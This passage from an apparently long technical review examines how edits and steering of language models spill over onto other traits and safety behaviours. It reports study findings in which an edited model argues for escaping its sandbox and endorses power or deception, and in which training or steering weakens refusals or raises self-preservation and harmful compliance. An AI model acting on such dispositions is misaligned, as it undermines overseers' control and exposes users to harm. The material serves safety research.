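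Defining the scope by where the trait shows is also somewhat circular. Opposition to LGBTQ rights was missing from 90% of the other contexts. If we counted those contexts as out of scope, we would be treating the model's failure to adopt the persona as evidence that the persona has a narrow scope. A trait can be absent from an answer because it has no bearing on the question or because the edit was too weak. To tell which, we need to know beforehand where the trait should show. A topic limit like the one in ConvSent specifies this, but only for edits narrower than a general trait.

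### Ten fact edits and a detour to Albania

The same audit can also examine an edit that really is supposed to be narrow. Pope and colleagues used ROME to make ten edits in a row to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with questions based on zsRE:

| Property | Edits |
|---|---|
| Date of death | Thomas Farnaby, 1815; Joan Standing, 16 May 2008 |
| Parent | father of Jane Seymour, Henry Seymour; mother of Bushra al-Assad, Reba al-Assad |
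| Place of residence at death | Abel Seyler, Tirana; Mohammad Naseem, Tajikistan |
| Entry into service | Kh-58, 1980; SR N15X class, 1990 |
| College or university | Gar Forman, Brown; Rose Ann Scamardella, Columbia |

The edits raised average accuracy on the edited questions from 0.358 to 0.983, with the new answers counted as correct. Accuracy on neighborhood prompts was 0.803 after the edits. If this score is the share of matching tokens, like the locality score in *KLOD*, the edits changed about a fifth of the predicted tokens.

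Pope and colleagues first checked whether the model's dispositions had changed with the ordinary single-token test. For each of the 135 persona categories, the test asks the model whether it agrees with a statement and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores moved by only about 0.015 on average. This test alone would suggest that ten small edits to facts had left the model's character unchanged.

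The audit of free-form answers used the Persona statements and two other prompt sets. BOLD consists of the openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The audit tested one hypothesis per context, and these are averages over three runs:

| Prompt set | Hypotheses tested | Validated | AUC within context | AUC across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
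| Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |

These AUCs are much lower than the 0.94 for prompted personas. At 0.626, given one answer from each model, the judge would order them correctly about 63% of the time, so most individual answers were weak evidence of which model wrote them. But the differences were widespread, with validated hypotheses for about three quarters of the BOLD contexts and 30% of the Persona contexts.

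We can be fairly sure that the audit does not report spurious differences for every changed model. Pope and colleagues also ran it on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It validated no hypotheses on the Persona statements and an average of 10 out of 50 on BOLD. The BOLD hypotheses were mostly about vague, incomplete or wrong completions, and none mentioned Harry Potter. So even for an edit with a clear boundary, whether the model seemed unchanged depended on the choice of prompts.

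The clearest effect of the ROME edits was topic drift. The edited model tended to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. When completing sentences about film and television actors, it often made them exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims. The hypothesis describing this drift had an AUC of 0.877 in its own context. The drift very likely comes from the edits, since two of their targets were Tirana and Tajikistan. The edited model also tended to turn open questions into questionnaires with rating scales and answer keys, which Pope and colleagues suspect came from the question format of the edits.

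They also report ethical drift. The edited model more often endorsed gaining influence or dominance and was more willing to justify harm or deception. In one context, about whether an AI wants to escape from a sandbox (an isolated testing environment), the original model treated the sandbox as a safety tool, while the edited model compared it to a prison and argued more often for getting out. This would be a serious side effect of changing a model's answer about the date of someone's death.

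However, the evidence for ethical drift is much weaker than for topic drift. The hypothesis about the sandbox had an AUC of 0.584, and similar hypotheses had AUCs of 0.595 (maximizing impact on the world) and 0.583 (deceiving people for a good cause). With 41 discoveries among 135 hypotheses and 200 ratings for each, the cutoff for validation is roughly 0.59, so all three are borderline. In other contexts, their AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. Hypotheses also tend to combine several differences, and the judge can succeed by detecting just one of them, such as a rating scale in the answer. The choice of judge also mattered a lot. When Pope and colleagues repeated the audit of the Persona statements with a Gemini model as the judge, only 9 hypotheses passed at the default settings.

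The topic drift alone is evidence against CounterFact's fifth assumption, that token probabilities can stand in for behavior. PersonalityEdit had already shown that the probabilities of pre-written opinions can misrepresent an intended change. In this case, unintended changes did not show up in the probability of a single word. On statements about neuroticism, the model's agreement fell by only 0.005, but the judge could tell the edited model's free-form answers from the original's with an AUC of 0.729. The original model wrote about distress in the first person and with sympathy, while the edited one brought up diagnoses and named psychological tests.

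It is less clear that the single-token test was wrong about dispositions. A sudden interest in Albania is a change in behavior, but it isn't a personality trait, and the model may have been as neurotic or as honest after the edits as before. The ethical drift would be a better counterexample if the evidence for it were stronger. The audit's results don't settle the question because its AUCs measure how well a judge can tell two models apart, not how much of any trait each model shows. To measure that, the judge would have to score the same free-form answers, from before and after the edits, for neuroticism, honesty and other traits.

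## Measuring locality across traits instead of prompts

A general trait such as agreeableness can show in almost any open-ended answer, so a developer who edits it has few prompts left for which the answers should stay the same. But the model's other traits should still stay the same, since a more agreeable model need not be more sycophantic, more neurotic or more willing to help with something dangerous. Hunter and colleagues measure this kind of locality by raising one of 24 traits in a model and checking what happens to the others. They were motivated by emergent misalignment and wanted to know whether such side effects could be predicted.

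Scoring traits separately reveals side effects of an edit that no choice of prompts could reveal on its own. For example, a separate score for sycophancy would show whether an edit only made a model kinder or also led it to praise bad plans.

### Raising one trait and scoring the rest

Besides agreeableness, the 24 traits include sycophancy, narcissism, power-seeking, cooperation, concern for animals and how confidently the model states its views. Each trait has its own test questions. The LLM judge discards answers that give no evidence about the trait, so a question about miles and kilometers would not count toward the agreeableness score. Adding arithmetic questions therefore could not make an edit look more local.

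Hunter and colleagues strengthen each trait in four ways. The simplest is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation to show the trait. The second is to put eight sample questions and answers in the prompt, and the third is to fine-tune the model on 50 such samples. The fourth is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each training question and the reward for each answer is the judge's score for the trait.

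They used the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, which has had no training as an assistant, and the larger chat model Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They did not try every method on every model, partly because a base model has no system prompt. They ran ten combinations of model and method on each of 24 traits, for a total of 240 runs.

### From judge scores to spillover

Let M be the original model and E(M, A) the same model after method E has raised trait A. The spillover onto another trait B is the change in B's score:

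$$S_{M,E}(A \to B) = L_B(E(M,A)) - L_B(M)$$

The score of a model X on trait B is an average over B's test questions, P_B:

$$L_B(X) = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{|P_B|}\sum_{p \in P_B} \text{logit}\left(\frac{s_B(X,p)+0.5}{101}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here s_B(X, p) is the judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of the answer to question p. The fraction turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and the logit stretches the two ends of the scale, so a rise from 1 to 5 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. σ_B is the standard deviation of these logits across the original model and all the versions of it that method E produced. Dividing by it makes traits with a wide spread of scores comparable to traits with a narrow one.

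With only three traits, the results would fit in a small table. These numbers are invented.

| Trait raised | Change in agreeableness | Change in sycophancy | Change in risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Risk-taking | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Each row is one edit. The diagonal, from 2.0 to 1.0, shows the on-target effects, and the other entries are spillover. The 0.8 in the top row could arise if the average logit for sycophancy rose from −2.0 to −0.8 and σ_B was 1.5, since 1.2 divided by 1.5 is 0.8. Raising agreeableness changed the other two traits by an average of 0.5 in absolute value, which is 0.25 of the on-target effect. The ratios for the other two rows are 0.30 and 0.45, so the median is 0.30.

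This approach drops two of the assumptions behind CounterFact's score. It defines nearness between traits, whereas CounterFact defined it between subjects, such as two physicists (assumption 4). It also measures change by degree instead of scoring each prompt as pass or fail (assumption 6). The ratio penalizes edits that do nothing, which had perfect drawdown on ConvSent, because an edit with almost no on-target effect would get a very poor ratio from even a small random change in the other traits.

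### How far the other traits moved

Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 runs that did not raise the target trait by at least 0.2, and added 21 successful runs that lowered a trait instead. In the median run of the resulting 237, the average off-target change was 0.27 times the on-target change. The median was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and kind of model. Stronger edits tended to cause more off-target change, so a developer could reduce side effects by editing less, but would also get less of the intended change.

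*PERSONA* (2026) reports a comparable figure for a single pair of traits. Steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, and this side effect was 18% as large as the main effect. The paper describes the steering as highly targeted.

Some of the 0.27 must be noise. Two batches of answers from the same unchanged model would differ slightly, and taking absolute values turns every random difference into apparent spillover. With 100 questions per trait and a standard deviation of 1, noise could add as much as about 0.1 to the average off-target change. Kaplan's null test, which compares two such batches, would measure the amount.

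The average also hides some large individual effects. Fine-tuning a model to sound certain lowered its agreeableness by an average of 2.2 across the three models. Fine-tuning it to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training for cooperation is perhaps the most worrying example. It raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and both rose in all three models. It also lowered agreeableness by 0.52.

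The logit scale makes the result for harmful requests hard to interpret. If the original models scored close to 0 on most of these questions, a rise of a few points on the judge's scale could produce a large change in logits. The result is evidence that cooperation training weakened the models' refusals, but we can't infer that they now comply with most harmful requests.

### Spillover that does not depend on the target

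Hunter and colleagues tested several ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the measured spillover. Predictions that ranked every pair of traits correctly would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the results would score 0.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models on the same trait | 0.71 |
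| System prompts for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecast | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| Symmetry | 0.18 |

The best forecast came from other models, but all three had trained on the same sample answers. If the answers that show cooperation were also rather obliging, every model would learn both traits. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the models from those of the data.

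The drift forecast ignores which trait the developer raised. To predict the effect of A on B, it averages the effects on B of raising every other trait:

$$\hat{S}(A \to B) = \underset{A' \neq A,\; A' \neq B}{\text{mean}}\; S(A' \to B)$$

In the invented table, the drift forecast for the effect of agreeableness on sycophancy is 0.5, because risk-taking is the only other trait. That would make only 0.3 of the actual 0.8 change specific to agreeableness. Surprisingly, this crude forecast did as well on the real data as the one based on system prompts.

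The average fine-tuning run on Qwen3.5-9B made the model claim sentience more (0.72), comply with more harmful requests (0.56) and care less about the user (−0.99). Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat versions. Fine-tuning for almost any trait thus seems to undo some of the training that made the model an assistant. Much of the rise in harmful compliance after cooperation training may have little to do with cooperation.

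Training alone explains only part of the drift. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model three times on similar data meant to elicit no particular trait. On Qwen3.5-9B, these runs changed the same three traits by 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34, about a fifth to a third of the drift. Most of the drift therefore appeared only when the training pushed the model toward some trait. Perhaps answers that express any trait strongly are unlike a typical assistant's, so learning to write them moves the model away from that role.

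Anyone studying which traits are linked should subtract drift, but a developer about to release an edited model should leave it in, because users will encounter the weaker refusals whatever caused them.

### Looking for neighbors in human psychology

CounterFact takes its neighbors from Wikidata. The closest equivalent source for traits is probably personality psychology, which has measured how strongly traits correlate in people. If models learned these correlations from human writing, raising one trait in a model should shift the others roughly in line with them.

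To test this, Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of findings about people, such as a strong negative correlation between narcissism and honesty-humility, a trait that combines sincerity with modesty. Claude used the list to estimate how each trait relates to six underlying factors, then forecast the spillover between every pair of traits. The rank correlation between forecast and actual spillover was 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human evidence. Some of the error may be Claude's, since the list gave no correlation for many pairs and Claude had to fill them in. For cooperation, the forecast got the signs of the main effects backward.

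In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered models along the Big Five traits and also found that the side effects only partly matched a standard grouping of those traits in human psychology. More agreeable people tend to be more conscientious and less neurotic, and more extraverted people tend to be more open. Only 46% of the cases they could test fit this pattern, and none of the 13 models fit it completely.

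Blas and colleagues also report a "leakage" score, which was 0.4 for one model and 0.7 for another. These values are not comparable with 0.27, although they look much worse. Leakage is the average correlation between the target trait and the others as the steering gets stronger. If the target rose from 1 to 5 in equal steps while another trait rose from 3.00 to 3.09 in equal steps, their correlation would be 1 even though the side effect was tiny. Blas and colleagues describe leakage as movement per unit of steering, which a correlation does not measure.

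Instead of borrowing a list of neighbors from psychology, one can derive it from the models. Hunter and colleagues took 19 of their traits, subtracted each method's average spillover to remove drift, and used factor analysis to find groups of traits that rise and fall together. Three groups accounted for about half the variance and were nearly the same in all three models:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
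- agreeableness and caring about the user, with punitiveness and spite at the opposite end
- honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

On this evidence, sycophancy surprisingly belongs with narcissism rather than agreeableness. Self-preservation fits none of the groups. The groups are somewhat provisional because they come from all four methods combined, and the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait supported only one or two groups by themselves.

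Even a good list of neighboring traits would be incomplete without the direction of each effect. The symmetry forecast assumes that A affects B as much as B affects A, and for fine-tuning it did worst of all, at 0.18. For instance, training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty-humility almost unchanged. The forecast did much better for reinforcement learning, at 0.56. Which traits count as near therefore depends on the training method as well as the traits, whereas the careers of two physicists are separate facts whichever method a developer uses to edit one of them.

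### How the choice of traits shapes the result

The ratio depends on which traits the researchers include in the battery. Suppose we added "warmth" to the invented table, and the edit that raises agreeableness also raised warmth by 1.9, as we would expect from a near-synonym. The ratio for that edit would rise from 0.25 to 0.48, though the edited model would be the same. Adding a trait that the edit hardly affects would lower the ratio.

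*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) provides an extreme case. Yap steered a model toward five traits that matter for AI agents, then tested it in scenarios where it could use tools such as web search or ask the user for help. A run gets one point for autonomy if the model never asks the user, and one point for deference if it asks at least once. The two scores always add up to one, so an edit that raises one must lower the other by the same amount.

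Yap concludes that all five steering vectors mostly shift a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user. That may well be right, since the vectors for the other traits also made the model ask fewer questions. But the scores for autonomy and deference would have shown such a link in any model.

Hunter and colleagues screened their questions for this kind of overlap. They wrote sample answers showing a high and a low level of each trait, and had the judge score every answer on all the other traits too. If the two answers to a question also differed too much on more than one other trait, they rewrote or replaced the question. This makes the remaining spillover more informative, because less of it comes from questions that mix traits together. It probably also makes the spillover smaller than a developer would see in practice, since ordinary training data and users'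 questions have not been filtered this way. For example, a request for comments on a short story, where kindness and flattery are easy to confuse, might not pass the filter.

Each combination of trait, method and model also ran only once. We can have some confidence in a median over 237 runs, but much less in any single cell, except where three models agree. The 0.27 covers only runs that worked, so it leaves out edits that missed their target but still changed other traits.

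One failure was agreeableness, which fine-tuning did not raise enough in either chat model, perhaps because both were already very agreeable. The fine-tuning results for how agreeableness affects other traits therefore come only from the base model, although system prompts and reinforcement learning did raise agreeableness in the chat models.

### When the words already imply the change

Some spillover follows from what the traits mean. A model that seeks power will usually also act to keep itself running, because it can't use power after someone shuts it down. Hunter and colleagues say they expected spillover between power-seeking and self-preservation, and they concede that their measure treats it like any other spillover.

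In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a measure that does separate them. They asked eight models to adopt one of 13 styles that chatbot developers often request, such as friendly, professional or helpful. A judge then compared each answer with one written without the request. If the request was for friendliness, the judge might be asked which answer was more professional. The win rate W is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the answer written with the request, so 50% means no effect.

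To estimate what the words themselves imply, Cho and colleagues compare numerical representations of the two style names. Call the similarity C. They convert both quantities to comparable scales, with N for how far the win rate lies above 50% and Z for how far the similarity lies above the average for all pairs. The side-effect score for requesting a and measuring b is

$$SES(a,b) = |N - Z| \cdot \min(|N|, |Z|)$$

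if N and Z have opposite signs and the win rate differs significantly from 50%. Otherwise the score is zero. A shift therefore counts as a side effect only if it conflicts with the similarity of the names.

When asked to be friendly in everyday conversation, one Llama model won only 37.6% of the comparisons on professionalism, which gives an N of −0.789. The names "friendly" and "professional" are more similar than average, with a Z of 1.467. Z and N have opposite signs, so the score is 2.256 × 0.789, or about 1.78. Friendly and professional was the highest-scoring pair in everyday conversation for six of the eight models.

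Side effects were common before any such filtering. Across all pairs, the average win rate was 16.6 percentage points away from 50%, and the similarity of the trait names explained only 12.9% of the variation. But name similarity is only a rough measure of what one trait implies about another, so much of the remaining variation could still come from the traits' meanings.

The score can also miss harmful side effects that are expected. Suppose a developer makes a model more agreeable and it also becomes more sycophantic. If the two trait names are more similar than average, the rise in sycophancy matches the forecast and scores zero, although this is the side effect many developers would most want to know about. Conversely, when one Gemma model was asked to be impartial, its top-ranked side effect in task-oriented conversation was becoming slightly more professional (a 55% win rate), a change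 few developers would mind. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not establish whether a shift is harmful or contrary to what a developer wanted.

Cho and colleagues also found that friendly answers contained more words like "wonderful" and "lovely" and more offers of further help, which made them friendlier but, as a side effect, less professional. When they asked for both styles at once, the suppressed style recovered by 28.5 points on average, but the main style lost 13.5. If a single word counts as evidence for one trait and against another, even a perfectly precise edit to the model can't completely separate the two traits.

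The cross-scores that Hunter and colleagues used to filter questions might be a better basis for such a correction than the similarity of names. They show how much a typical agreeable answer also counts as sycophantic before any edit. Subtracting that overlap from the measured spillover would leave the part that the edit added, though a developer might still object to the overlap.

### Spanish in capital letters

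Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, avoided overlap in meaning by choosing two unrelated traits. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learned both habits and kept them on other topics.

Tan and colleagues wanted to teach a model one of two habits, speaking Spanish or writing in capitals, using training examples that all showed both. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, it learned Spanish and wrote in normal case. They call this inoculation, and suggest that it works because the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

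Tan and colleagues used an LLM judge to score whole answers for their main results. To study a smaller model more closely, they used ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O. They measured the probability the model assigned to "WATER", which shows capitals without Spanish, and to "Agua", which shows Spanish without capitals. When they inoculated against Spanish, the capitalized English answers quickly became very likely during training, while the Spanish answers did not.

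These probes have much of what made CounterFact work. Each has a named rival answer, the probability of a word or two can stand in for behavior, and nobody has to judge how Spanish an answer is. This works because both traits have discrete surface forms and can occur in any combination. However, one of the ten questions asks for the opposite of "yes", which is "No" in both languages, so it can test only for capitals.

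Results could be unstable even with good probes. In a separate test of whole answers, the smaller model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalized English 35% of the time when the system prompt described it as a helpful assistant, and 75% of the time when the prompt also included an instruction to be concise. In the larger model, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

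A kind but frank comment on a bad short story would show agreeableness without sycophancy, much as "WATER" shows capitals without Spanish. But there are many ways to write such a comment, and someone has to judge whether each one is frank enough.

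## Checking a list of behaviors that must not change

How local an edit looks depends on which traits researchers test. A developer can choose these deliberately by listing, before the edit, the behaviors and abilities that must not change. For an edit meant to make an assistant more agreeable, the list might include refusing dangerous requests, converting miles to kilometers correctly and advising against an unhealthy diet.

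Each item needs a test and a tolerance. Let D_b(f) be the score of model f on item b, with higher scores better, f_ref a reference model, and τ_b the largest loss the developer will accept. The edited model f_e passes if

$$D_b(f_e) \ge D_b(f_{ref}) - \tau_b \quad \text{for every item } b \text{ on the list}$$

This condition allows every answer to change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this kind of check to companies in regulated industries. Whenever they change the model, they rerun a fixed set of tests and look for breaches such as weaker refusals or new factual errors, but do not require identical text.

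### What SteeringSafety steers and measures

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) groups 18 datasets into nine areas of behavior and steers models in five of them. One intervention removes a model's refusals, which shows how easily steering can disable them. Two reduce hallucination, meaning statements that contradict a text the user supplied or that have no basis in any source. The last two reduce bias, either agreement with toxic statements about a group or stereotyped answers. The other four areas are reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgment, and social behaviors such as sycophancy, favoring particular brands and claiming human qualities.

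They score each intervention by the share of the distance to a perfect score that it closes, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 counts as 0.25. They call unwanted change entanglement:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{steered} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here y_d is the model's score on dataset d, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the steered area. Changes of 1, 2 and 9 points give an entanglement of 5.4, more than their plain average of 4, because squaring gives large changes more weight. These are the averages across three models, in percentage points:

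| Area measured | Refusals removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A developer who tested only reasoning would have approved almost all of these interventions. Some changes were far larger than the averages. Social behaviors got worse by as much as 76%, and removing refusals lowered accuracy on simple moral questions by up to 26%.

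Entanglement counts improvements as well as losses. Siu and colleagues found that 515 of 990 changes were harmful and 343 were beneficial, but the harmful changes tended to be larger and made up 84.3% of the total by size. They left political views out of this count and out of the table because neither direction is an improvement. Steering against hallucination moved one model's views 28% to the left and another's 25% to the right. Political views therefore need limits in both directions, but the condition above sets only a lower limit.

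The next table shows the benefit of each intervention divided by its entanglement, for the five steering methods tested. ACE and DIM remove a component from the model's activations, and the others add a vector. Panickssery and colleagues used CAA for sycophancy.

| Method | Refusal: Gemma 2B | Refusal: Llama 8B | Refusal: Qwen 7B | Halluc.: Gemma 2B | Halluc.: Llama 8B | Halluc.: Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
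| ACE | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| DIM | – | 6.70 | 4.62 | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| CAA | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| PCA | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| LAT | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

A negative number means that steering made its own target worse. No method is best in every case, so a developer can't pick a safe one from the literature and skip the tests. A high ratio doesn't guarantee small side effects either. On Llama, ACE closed more than half the distance to its target, so a ratio of 7.91 implies an entanglement of at least 6 points. Setting a tolerance on each item prevents a large benefit from offsetting a large side effect, as it can in a ratio.

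### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can also make it more likely to state things it does not know. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compares two remedies that use a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait. One subtracts the hallucination vector whenever the model generates text. The other, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. Because the added vector already pushes the model toward hallucination, there is less pressure during training to build the trait into the weights. Inoculation prompting relies on much the same idea.

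Training on 1,000 new facts raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the vector strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level cut this accuracy to 37%, but preventative steering kept it at 79% and also preserved the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The list of checks covered hallucination, the new facts and MMLU, but not refusal.

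### What happened to refusal

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added three safety tests to the list. They fine-tuned one Llama and two Qwen chat models on data that elicits either hallucination or sycophancy, and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all layers, so they tested a close variant of the recommended procedure.

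The training data raised trait scores from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The table shows how much steering limited this increase and the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that the models complied with.

| Vector | Model | Trait score, strength 3 | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
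| Hallucination | Qwen 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector lowered harmful compliance by 39 to 85 points but lowered the hallucination score by at most 30. Most of the change in refusal had happened by strength 1.25, and at that strength all three models still scored above 96% for hallucination. Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector affects refusal more strongly than it affects hallucination, its intended target.

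They are clearly right in percentage points, but the trait scores started so close to the ceiling that the comparison depends on the scale. If the smaller Qwen model's hallucination score started at 99%, it would have fallen by 3.4 on a logit scale like the one Hunter and colleagues use for traits, and harmful compliance would have fallen by 4.0, a less striking difference.

Either way, refusal changed a great deal, but on the usual checks, MMLU varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and the coherence of the answers held steady or improved slightly. Testing only the behaviors on the three-item list would not have revealed the change at all.

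Adding one refusal test to the list might not have been enough. With the sycophancy vector, the larger Qwen model's HarmBench result did not change, its score on a second test fell from 67% to 61% (lower is better), and its compliance with the unsafe requests in a third, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Whether the edit passed would therefore depend on which refusal test was on the list. Each result comes from a single run without error bars, so small shifts such as the 3.7 points on Llama may be noise.

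### A side effect or a repair

With no steering (strength 0), compliance rates are surprisingly high for chat models, especially after training on the hallucination data. The data must therefore account for the gap between 8.2% and 61.0% on Llama. Tang and colleagues think that this training seriously weakened refusal, and that much of the steering's effect may have been to counteract the damage.

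Whether the vector had a side effect depends on which model is used for comparison. They compared the steered models with models fine-tuned on the same data without steering, and did not report refusal results for the original chat models. Siu and colleagues used a different set of requests and found compliance below 5% in their unsteered models, which included the same Llama model and the smaller Qwen. For illustration, the last column below assumes 5% for all three original models. Positive numbers mean more harmful compliance.

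| Vector and model | Change from the fine-tuned model | Change from the original model, if it complied 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 8B | −39.0 | +17.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen 7B | −67.9 | −0.6 |
| Hallucination, Qwen 14B | −84.9 | +1.3 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | +3.7 | +6.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 7B | −6 | +9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 0 | +43 |

With a tolerance of 5 points in either direction, the hallucination vector fails on all three models when the baseline is the fine-tuned model, and the sycophancy vector passes on two. When the baseline is the assumed original, the hallucination vector passes on both Qwen models, where it looks like a nearly complete repair, and the sycophancy vector fails on all three. The larger Qwen model is the most extreme case, because sycophancy steering left its HarmBench result unchanged, yet a developer who released it would be releasing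 a model that complied with almost half of the harmful requests. If the original models complied more than 5% of the time, every number in the last column would be lower.

The repair could be the intended effect of preventative steering. If the vector supplied some of the change that training would otherwise have made to the weights, the weights would have changed less and the models would have kept more of their original refusals. The vector may also promote refusal itself, in which case the models might have become more reluctant to answer harmless requests too. The audit reports no test of harmless requests. Scores for the original models and a run with a random vector of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

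CounterFact's score depends on having a reference answer that should hold (assumption 2). This is harder to satisfy for dispositions than for facts, because the two candidates for the reference are versions of a model that may differ by more than 50 points.

As with drift, the choice of reference model depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know what the vector does should compare the edited model with the fine-tuned model, and a developer deciding on a release should compare it with the model people use now. For a few items, the developer can instead set an absolute limit, such as complying with no more than 5% of clearly harmful requests. This is possible because people broadly agree on the right response to such requests, whereas they have no similar standard for how kind a comment on a short story should be.

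Repeated edits also require choosing whether to compare each version with the starting version or the previous one. If each edit may lower a score by 2 points relative to the previous version, ten edits can lower it by 20 points without failing a check. *TAME* (2026), a study of systems that improve themselves step by step, measured how often some category of performance ended more than 0.2 below its starting level. This happened in about 1% of runs or fewer when each version was compared with the starting version, with a tolerance of 0.05. Comparing each version with the last accepted one protected the categories only when the tolerance was zero, and that blocked many useful changes. In one setting, the zero-tolerance rule allowed a gain of 0.08, compared with 0.48 for a rule based only on the average.

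### Neurons that serve a trait and an ability

Ability tests are still useful, even though the MMLU scores in the audit were flat. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined an older method that gives a Llama 3 model a personality by changing the activity of about 20,000 neurons. The unedited model solved 75.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Making it more agreeable lowered that score by 15.1 points, making it less agreeable lowered it by 33.2, and making it less open to experience lowered it by 66.0. They conclude that many of these neurons contribute to both personality and general abilities.

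The paper's own method, DPN-LE, compares the model's activity on text that shows a high level of a trait with its activity on text that shows a low level. For openness, 40.5% of the neurons in one layer differed substantially between the two, which suggests that the trait is spread widely through the network. DPN-LE keeps only the roughly 1,400 neurons with the largest differences. The loss on GSM8K shrank to 5.8 points when agreeableness was raised, and the score rose by 1.1 points when it was lowered. The average GSM8K loss across five traits fell from 16.0 to 10.3 points for raising a trait and from 40.8 to 5.1 for lowering one.

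Part of this improvement comes from a weaker edit. Zheng and colleagues report an average trait score of 9.1 out of 10, close to the older method's 9.4, but they ran the ability tests at a lower strength, where the trait score was 8.0. Even at that strength, the basic version of DPN-LE lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, slightly more than the older method did, though a version that gives more weight to the most trait-specific neurons lowered them slightly less.

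Some of the lost accuracy may be part of the trait. Accuracy fell 29.3 points when the older method made the model less conscientious, and careless people do make more mistakes in arithmetic. Putting accuracy on the list is a decision to count those mistakes as failures, even when they fit a careless persona.

### Pass marks and missing items

A pass mark means little if researchers choose it after seeing the results. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets its pass mark in advance, on separate data. In its test of steering toward refusal, CAA met the requirement to preserve general abilities on all four models, and another method failed it on all four. But the requirement covers only reading, knowledge and language tests, so an edit that weakened honesty could still pass.

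The tolerance also has to be larger than the noise. Siu and colleagues measured sycophancy with 110 prompts, and they advise reading their results on social behaviors as trends. A percentage based on 110 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a tolerance of 2 points would reject some harmless edits and approve some harmful ones by chance.

They also used a tolerance that needs no list of behaviors, rejecting any steering setting whose average KL divergence from the unsteered model on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. But the filter measures divergence only at the first token of the answer, and settings that passed it still changed social behaviors considerably.

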